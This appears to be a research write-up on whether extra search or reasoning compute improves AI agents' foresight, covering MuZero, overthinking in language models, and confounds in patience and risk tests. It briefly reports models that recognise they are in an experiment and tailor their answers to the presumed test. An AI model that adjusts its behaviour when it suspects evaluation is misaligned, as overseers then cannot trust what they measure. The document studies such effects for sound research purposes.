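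Nguyen and Ramanujan prove that even perfect leaf scores don't prevent this if the search spreads its simulations very evenly. The search averages the values of the positions under each move, and far enough down the tree, good and bad moves lead to nearly the same proportion of winning positions. Between 40% and 50% of the chess positions they sampled were almost as unforgiving as their hardest games, but they didn't test whether extra search causes worse moves in chess.

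### MuZero with too much search

Extra search has also reduced the scores of trained agents. Hamrick and colleagues normally gave MuZero between 10 and 150 simulations per move, depending on the game. When they raised the budget to 625 simulations, its median score fell by 4.7 points.

They then replaced the learned model with the game's true simulator. The loss disappeared, so errors in the learned model probably explain much of it. But even a perfect model added little on most tasks, with a median gain of only about 2 points over the normal budget. Ms. Pac-Man was an exception, where the agent more than doubled its normal score at 625 simulations. That improvement came partly from information in the simulator that a player can't see, such as when the ghosts would stop being safe to eat.

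Any amount of breadth-first search, which tries every action at one level before going deeper, dramatically lowered scores, even with the true simulator. In Sokoban, for example, five simulations were enough to try each possible first action once and pick the one with the highest estimated value, but this did much worse than following the network's top-ranked action without searching.

Since the simulator was exact, the problem must have come from the value estimates. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that these estimates are least accurate for actions the network rarely takes. Breadth-first search examines those actions as readily as others, while MuZero's usual search is guided by the network's action probabilities and mostly avoids them.

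The two kinds of error also appeared at different budgets. In Pac-Man mazes the agent had not seen, scores began to fall at 125 simulations with the learned model and at 3,125 with the true simulator. The true simulator delayed the decline but didn't prevent it, because the search still relied on imperfect value estimates and preferences.

Guei and colleagues found that the effect of running more simulations depended on the game, even with the same algorithm. More simulations improved play in Go and Gomoku, a five-in-a-row board game. Thousands of simulations made play worse in Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man, possibly because value errors accumulated. The number of simulations made no difference in Pong, because the agent could already reach the best score consistently. All three Atari agents had a discount factor of 0.997, so differences in how they weighted future rewards can't explain why more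 simulations hurt play in Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man but not in Pong.

### Language models at larger budgets

The cause of a ceiling is harder to find in a language model, because researchers usually can't replace its forecasts and value estimates separately. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Limited Reasoning Space*, propose that errors accumulate until further reasoning does more harm than good. In their model, each step multiplies the existing error by e^λ and adds new noise with variance σ². If a model can tolerate a total error variance of Ψ, the longest useful chain of reasoning has about

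N* = (1/2λ) × ln(1 + Ψ(e^(2λ) − 1)/σ²)

steps. For example, if errors grow by about 10% per step (λ = 0.1) and the model can tolerate 100 times the noise of one step, the limit is about 16 steps. Halving the noise raises it only to 19.

Li and colleagues tested models on olympiad maths problems. Accuracy rose and then fell as they added parallel lines of reasoning, and it also eventually fell as they searched deeper through a tree of partial solutions. Success dropped below 10% when a chain of reasoning passed about 20 steps. They also built a system that monitors the model's attention for signs of uncertainty. When these build up, the system has the model summarise what it has verified, discards the rest of the reasoning, and restarts from the summary. This raised the success rate of Llama-3-70B from 12.5% to 42.7%.

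These results are weak evidence of a general limit. Harder problems tend to need longer chains, so the length may not have caused the failures. The baseline is also uncertain, because in another of the paper's tables the closely related Llama-3.1-70B has a success rate of 76.8% on the same benchmark with ordinary reasoning. The theory assumes that errors keep growing, but a model that checks its work can correct some of them. Most of the models date from 2024, and *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* found that newer ones lose accuracy when made to reason less.

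Generating more text doesn't always advance the reasoning. *When Reasoning Beats Scale* (2025) had a small reasoning model judge candidate answers. The model's accuracy peaked at around 1,024 tokens, and larger budgets made its reasoning more repetitive. In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025), models given more than 1,000 to 3,000 tokens often contradicted their earlier reasoning and replaced correct steps with wrong ones. In a test of foresight, a model could likewise spend thousands of extra tokens rechecking step 1 without reaching step 4.

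A different reasoning strategy can raise the ceiling without changing the model. *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need* (2025) compared several strategies at a range of budgets, and the more sophisticated ones exceeded the ceiling that simple ones reached. If a new strategy makes a model choose the later reward at the same budget, the old ceiling probably came from how the model used its compute.

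A model may also work out the later consequence but choose without using it, like the four-in-a-row players whose moves didn't reflect their deeper lines of play. More reasoning might then improve its forecasts without affecting its choices.

### Finding the cause

Several of these causes can operate at once, so a researcher may need more than one follow-up experiment. For each cause, the table lists a manipulation and the result to expect if that cause is the main one.

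| Why the curve is flat | What to change | What should then happen |
|---|---|---|
| The task needs no more depth | Move the later payoff further away, keeping it the better choice | Extra compute starts to affect choices again |
| Scores are already at their maximum | Use harder items | Scores fall at low compute and rise as compute increases |
| The agent doesn't use the extra compute | Record the compute it uses, and test lower caps | Use levels off where the curve does, and lower caps change choices |
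| Forecasts share the same errors | Supply an accurate forecast | The agent chooses the later reward even with little compute |
| The model of the world is inaccurate | Replace it with a true simulator, or train it on more data | The best search depth increases |
| The leaf estimates are poor | Keep the simulator, but continue each line to a real outcome or a settled position | Choices improve without any change in the model |
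| Extra compute goes into breadth or repetition | Keep total compute fixed, but use more of it to examine later steps | The agent chooses the later reward more often |
| The agent ignores what it foresees | Check that its own forecast is accurate, then restate it just before the choice | Choices move toward the forecast |
| The agent is impatient | Supply an accurate forecast, then shorten the delay | The forecast alone changes little, but the agent switches when the delay is short enough |

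## Does extra compute change what the agent wants?

Testing foresight this way means assuming that extra compute doesn't change the agent's goals. But long reasoning might make an agent more patient, more cautious, or more likely to play the part of a prudent adviser, and any of these changes could produce a rising response curve.

Four things besides foresight could be changing:

- The agent's goals change. It gives the later reward 60% of its face value after brief reasoning and 80% after long reasoning.
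- The agent applies the same goals more consistently. It makes fewer slips, so its choices follow its values more closely.
- The agent reinterprets the task. It might start to count the trouble of collecting a later payment, or decide that it is choosing for someone who needs cash.
- The agent works out what the experimenter expects. It recognises a test of patience and gives the answer that such a test seems to favour.

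An experimenter can distinguish greater patience from greater consistency by varying the size of the later reward. Suppose, for example, that the log-odds of waiting are κ × (D × L − 10), where 10 is the immediate reward, L is the later reward, D is the weight the agent gives L, and κ (kappa) measures how closely the agent's choices follow its values.

| Agent | Waits for 15 | Waits for 20 | Indifferent at |
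|---|---|---|---|
| Brief reasoning (D = 0.6, κ = 0.1) | 48% | 55% | 16.7 |
| More consistent (D = 0.6, κ = 1) | 27% | 88% | 16.7 |
| More patient (D = 0.8, κ = 0.1) | 55% | 65% | 12.5 |

If an experiment offered only the reward of 20, the more consistent agent and the more patient agent would both wait for it more often. Testing the reward of 15 as well distinguishes them, because the more consistent agent waits for that reward less often, while the more patient agent waits for it more often.

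### Choices with nothing to forecast

Imas and colleagues used puzzles to check for a general change in people's thinking. For a language model, the main check uses choices that state every payoff and delay, such as $100 now or $105 in a year. The model doesn't have to work out any consequences, so if its choices change with compute, something other than foresight has changed.

The model may still need to do arithmetic to judge an offer. Waiting a month for $103 instead of taking $100 now earns 3%, which amounts to an annual interest rate of about 35%. A model that works out the annual rate only when it reasons for longer will look more patient, even though it doesn't care any more about the future. The check therefore also needs to test whether the model can do the calculation.

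*EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) provides such a pair of tests. In its patience test, a model chooses for a user between $100 now and a larger sum in one month, six months, one year or five years. The larger sum rises in small steps, for example from $101 to $120 for the one-year delay. The model answers each question 20 times, with the order of the options reversed half the time. The patience score is the annual interest rate, between 0% and 20%, that best fits the choices, so a model that starts choosing to wait a year when the later sum reaches about $105 scores about 5%. A reliability score measures how closely the choices fit that rate.

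In the competence test, the experimenter also tells the agent that the user wants decisions consistent with a particular interest rate, from 1% to 20%. The sums offered fall just above and just below the break-even point, so every question has a right answer. Because the preference is given, the test checks the agent's calculation. In the control group that receives a correct forecast, the experimenter instead observes the agent's preference.

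Patience scores for 16 models ranged from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Poor arithmetic probably doesn't explain that spread, since all 15 models that took the competence test scored between 0.94 and 1.00. Patience scores also didn't depend much on incidental wording, because giving the user any of 36 different names made no significant difference in the six models tested this way.

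Competence has improved quickly. Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) tested nine earlier models in *LLM economicus?*, and only three passed their competence test for time discounting, which required a model to value money less the longer the delay and to prefer some money to none. Fish and colleagues argue that this is closer to a test of reliability, since a model can meet both conditions without being able to apply an interest rate.

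The EconEvals scores compare different models. The prompt asks every model to explain its reasoning, so a model with a reasoning budget of zero could still deliberate in its answer. An experimenter comparing budgets would have to change that prompt, and should then run both the competence and patience tests at every budget. If competence is already near 1 at the lowest budget and the patience score still changes at higher budgets, arithmetic does not explain the change, though it may if both scores change together.

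Money is also an awkward reward for measuring patience. Someone who can earn 5% in a savings account has a reason to take $100 now over $103 in a year, however patient they are, because the $100 would grow to $105. If a model considers the account only after long reasoning, its score would move toward 5% without any change in its patience. Points that the agent cannot save, lend or invest avoid this problem.

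### Reasoning and patience

In *Sparks of Rationality*, turning reasoning on or off changed Qwen3-8B's implied discounting, but in both modes the model required a larger premium for a longer delay, as an agent with an orderly time preference should. Most of the other models did not show this pattern. With reasoning on, the smaller Qwen3-4B even seemed to require less compensation for longer delays.

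These results are a reason to measure reliability before asking whether a preference has changed. If no discount rate fits a model's choices well, the best-fitting rate can change between compute budgets from noise alone.

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) found that written reasoning strengthened present bias in a model with 4 billion parameters but made one with 8 billion more patient. Both models were fairly patient at baseline. The paper measures discounting with a number k, where a reward delayed by d days keeps 1/(1 + kd) of its value. The models had a k below 0.005, compared with about 0.013 for people, so a reward 100 days away keeps at least 67% of its value for the models and about 43% for people.

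The paper's main model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, also failed a simple test in which the prompt gave it all the information it needed. The prompt set a deadline and offered a choice between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years. When the deadline was between one and five years away, only the $20,000 could arrive in time, but the model chose the ten-year option 47% to 53% of the time. Its choice depended largely on the order of the options. Several frontier models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose coherently 95% to 100% of the time. A discount rate fitted to the weaker model's choices may therefore be weak evidence of any goal it has.

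So the assumption that patience stays fixed can be wrong, and it's hard to predict which way patience will change. These studies compare reasoning with no reasoning, mostly in small models, so they don't show whether patience would change between, say, 1,000 and 16,000 tokens in a current frontier model.

### Risk, caution and position

Reasoning can also change how an agent treats risk, which matters here because later rewards are often less certain. A model that becomes more cautious might take a sure early reward, or it might save for the future.

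Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, measure risk aversion and consistency separately. They had models choose between two investments with stated returns and risks, using a single token to answer. They value each investment at μ − βR, where μ is the expected return and R grows with risk. Here β measures risk aversion and κ, as in the table above, measures consistency, meaning how strongly a difference in value affects the choice. All 12 models were risk-averse before any written reasoning, and β varied almost fourfold between them.

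They also compared four models with and without reasoning. Reasoning made choices more deterministic, as greater consistency would. But risk aversion rose in some cases and fell in others, so reasoning changed more than consistency. It also often strengthened position bias, the tendency to choose an option because of its place in the list.

Position bias is strongest in close choices, where a test of patience is most sensitive. In the single-token experiment, position never determined the choice when one investment was better in every respect. When the two were about equally attractive, models chose the same position in both orders 42% of the time.

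Randomising the order doesn't fully solve this. Suppose an agent chooses the later reward 10% of the time on its merits, and extra reasoning leads it to choose by position half the time. Averaged over both orders, the choices made by position favour the later reward 50% of the time, so its total share rises from 10% to 30%. The agent looks more patient when it is only choosing by position more often. Experimenters can detect this by presenting each item in both orders and counting how often the agent picks the same position.

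*Sparks of Rationality* reports more favourable effects of reasoning. When several models answered without reasoning, their willingness to gamble barely depended on whether the gamble was worth taking. Qwen3-4B with reasoning switched sharply from the sure sum to the gamble once the gamble's expected value exceeded that sum. Models that reasoned also violated fewer of the standard axioms of rational choice, such as the rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C.

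This gain in consistency doesn't extend to every irrelevant influence. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, gave seven models 30 management decisions, each in a plain version and a version with a feature that should not matter, such as an arbitrary number or a different framing. More reasoning did not reliably reduce the influence of these features. A one-line instruction to restate the numbers in the question reduced the effect of the arbitrary number on all five relevant items, which longer reasoning had not done. With so few items, the result was not quite significant (p = 0.057).

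The study covers six biases with only five items each, and impatience is not among them. Its range of compute was narrow. Claude Haiku 4.5 used an average of 437 reasoning tokens with a cap of 1,024 and only 620 with a cap of 8,192, while GPT-5.1 used about 117 at every setting above zero. Kraishan therefore analysed the tokens the models actually used. The lack of a clear trend gives mild support to the assumption that goals stay fixed, but it is little evidence about much longer reasoning.

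The content of a model's reasoning may affect its choices more than the length does. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) studies decisions in which a model puts protecting a particular subject ahead of comparing the physical consequences of its two options. Inserting reasoning that prioritized protection made this choice more likely. But when the researchers changed only the thinking effort on the same 285 prompts, with four samples each, more thinking did not simply make the choice more common. Longer reasoning gives a model more chances both to bring up a priority and to compare consequences carefully. These effects can offset each other, so the rate of stated choices may stay flat even when both are present.

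### Playing a role and guessing the purpose

An agent that reinterprets its task can easily seem to have changed its goals. In EconEvals, Gemini 3 Pro Preview had a patience score of 11.3%, partly because it was especially reluctant to wait a month for small gains. Fish and colleagues point out that this reluctance would make sense if the model were allowing for the trouble of switching to the later payment. The prompt mentions no such trouble. If a model considered it only at higher compute budgets, the model would seem to grow less patient even though its attitude to delay hadn't changed.

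The experimenter can test for this by explicitly telling the model to maximise total points and to count each point equally, regardless of when it arrives. If the shift disappears, it probably depended on how the model interpreted an open question. The experimenter can also prompt separate copies at each budget to describe their interpretation of the goal, although these reports may be unreliable. Ross and colleagues found that, in choices involving losses, GPT-4 Turbo sometimes acted against its stated strategy.

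Some models also adapt their answers to the experiment. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh et al., 2025) reports a model that recognised a question as part of a discount-rate experiment and answered according to what people typically choose. A longer reasoning budget gives a model more room to notice that it is in an experiment. It may then become less patient if it concludes that the experimenter wants human-like answers, or more patient if it concludes that waiting is the "right" answer.

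In an extreme example from *Sparks of Rationality*, a model forecast the outcomes correctly but answered according to its assigned role. Researchers told Qwen3-4B to express fear, then asked it to choose between saving one life for certain and an option that would save either three or five. The second option is better whatever happens. The model's reasoning included the remark that "the user might be testing if the fear affects the moral judgment" and a calculation that the second option would save 3.5 lives on average. It still chose to save one, on the grounds that a frightened person would prefer certainty.

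In many of the study's tasks, emotional instructions had little effect on decisions unless the model reasoned before answering. This is a particular problem for a test of foresight, because a role mentioned in the prompt could influence decisions much more at a high compute budget than at a low one.

Experimenters can measure the influence of cues by adding them on purpose. Mazyaki and colleagues compare a model's choices under prompts that encourage it to think about the future with its choices under prompts that encourage it to think about the present. If the gap grows with the compute budget, extra compute is making the model follow cues more closely. Experimenters could also tell half the copies of the model that they expect patience and the other half that they expect impatience.

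### Reasoning and cooperation

The clearest case of a stated choice changing with extra reasoning concerns generosity. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had GPT-4o play a public goods game with three other players. Each player either keeps an endowment or contributes it to a pool, which is doubled and divided equally among the four. A player who contributes 100 points gets 50 back, and each of the others also gets 50. Contributing therefore leaves the player 50 points worse off whatever the others do, but it raises the group's total by 100.

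When asked directly, GPT-4o contributed in 96% of 100 trials. The rate fell by about 60% when the model first worked through five or six reasoning steps, and it was 33% with 15 steps. Asking the model to reconsider its first decision had a similar effect.

The game had one round and the prompt described its payoffs, so a longer planning horizon cannot explain the drop. GPT-4o may have come to care less about the other players. Or it may have wanted to maximise its own points all along, and realised that contributing was a poor way to do so only when it reasoned step by step. Step-by-step analysis may instead have made the question look like a game theory exercise, in which the textbook answer is to keep the endowment.

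One clue is in the reasoning steps, which GPT-4o generated from the original prompt. In one trial, the last of five steps was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest", so the procedure meant to help the model think also gave it a goal.

Li and Shirado also compared reasoning models with models that answer directly. OpenAI's o1 contributed in 20% of trials. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking contributed in 2%, compared with 100% for the ordinary Gemini 2.0 Flash. But these pairs differ in training as well as in compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet allows a fairer comparison because the same model can run with or without extended thinking. Extended thinking had a much smaller effect there, lowering the contribution rate from 99% to 93% and the share the model gave away in a game of simple generosity from 41% to 32%.

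All these models date from 2025 or earlier. More reasoning also doesn't always make agents worse partners. In the supply-chain negotiations between copies of GPT-5.2, the two sides achieved a larger share of the possible gains at higher reasoning effort. But if reasoning can change how much weight a model gives to other people's rewards, an experimenter can't assume that the weight it gives to later rewards stays fixed.

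### Does deliberation reveal goals or create them?

Suppose a model's patience score falls from 10% to 5% as its reasoning budget rises, while its competence stays near 1. It is not obvious which figure describes its true time preference.

One answer is the figure the model reaches after more thought. People usually treat their considered choices as a better guide to what they want than their first impulses, and some philosophers and economists define a person's true preferences as those they would have if they thought clearly and had full information. On this view, the model's goals never changed; the score of 10% was a mistake caused by haste, and deliberation revealed what the model wanted.

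The opposing view is that the model may have had no settled preference to reveal. On this view, it had tendencies, such as repeating financial advice, favouring certainty and trying to please the user, and reasoning combined them into a preference. The result depended on which considerations came up and in what order, so an equally careful line of reasoning might have ended at 12%.

The greater consistency in *Sparks of Rationality* fits the first view, because a model that reasons less hastily should reveal an orderly set of goals. But a model can also become consistent by adopting a rule while it reasons. When the prompt set no objective, the reasoning models tended to maximise expected money. That could be their underlying goal, or a convenient rule that models tend to adopt when they write out their analysis.

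Buchanan and Foster found that models answering with a single token ranked investments coherently, and that each model had a measurable attitude to risk. This is a problem for a strong version of the first view, because single-token answers should show little order if quick choices are only noisy versions of considered ones. Buchanan and Foster describe what they measured as the default preference a model has before it reasons, and they leave open whether it survives deliberation. A model could have an orderly preference before it deliberates and a different one afterwards, and we would need a further argument to conclude that only the later one is real.

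An experiment could provide evidence for either side by having some copies of an agent begin their reasoning with a sentence about how savings grow, and others with an equally long sentence about the user's present needs. If their patience scores start far apart and converge as the compute budget rises, deliberation seems to lead to a preference that doesn't depend on the opening sentence. If the scores stay apart, the opening sentence helped create the preference. Results on other kinds of choice suggest that such sentences can matter, since inserted sentences changed both the protective choices and the way Qwen3-32B interpreted everyday words in the study by Kou and colleagues.

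However, convergence would not be conclusive, because training may have taught every copy the same habit, such as calculating an interest rate and comparing it with 5%. That habit would produce the same preference every time.

Starting with a preference that the experimenter has installed would also help. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B toward a risk aversion of β = 0.0045, then measured 0.00456 on choices it had not seen. A researcher could install a discount factor in the same way and let the model reason at several budgets. If its choices on fully stated items stayed consistent with the installed factor across budgets, the fixed-goals assumption would hold for that model. If they drifted, the assumption would fail, but people could still dispute whether training had never reached the model's real goal or reasoning had created a new one.

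We can test foresight without knowing whether reasoning revealed the model's patience or created it, because in either case the extra patient choices did not come from a better forecast.

### Reporting a study when the check fails

If the agent's answers to fully stated choices change with compute, the researcher should report the patience, competence and reliability scores at every budget, next to the main response curve. The comparison with copies that received a correct forecast then becomes more important. The numbers below are invented.

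| Share choosing the later reward | Low budget | High budget |
|---|---|---|
| Copies that have to forecast it | 20% | 70% |
| Copies that receive a correct forecast | 60% | 80% |
| Gap | 40 points | 10 points |

With extra compute, the copies that had to forecast became 50 points more patient, but the copies with nothing left to foresee also became 20 points more patient, so it would be wrong to attribute the full 50 points to foresight. The gap between the groups narrowed from 40 points to 10, which suggests that forecasts improved as well. If the gap had stayed at 40, the rise in patience would have been no evidence of better foresight. Subtracting 20 from 50 would not give a precise measure of foresight's effect, because shares near 100% have little room to rise and because a more patient agent responds more strongly to the same improvement in its forecast. A fair report would say that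 compute probably improved foresight and also changed something else, and would list the other explanations the study could not exclude.

If the patience score changes between 64 and 1,024 tokens but stays steady from 1,024 to 16,384, the researcher can still interpret the response curve over the second range. The researcher should specify in advance, in the analysis plan, how small a change counts as steady.

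The researcher can also repeat the experiment with an explicit instruction to value all points equally, no matter when they arrive. If the model follows that instruction at every budget when the choices are fully stated, a rise with budget on items that require forecasting is much better evidence of foresight. However, this version tests how well the model can look ahead for an assigned goal, so it doesn't show how patient the model would be without the instruction.
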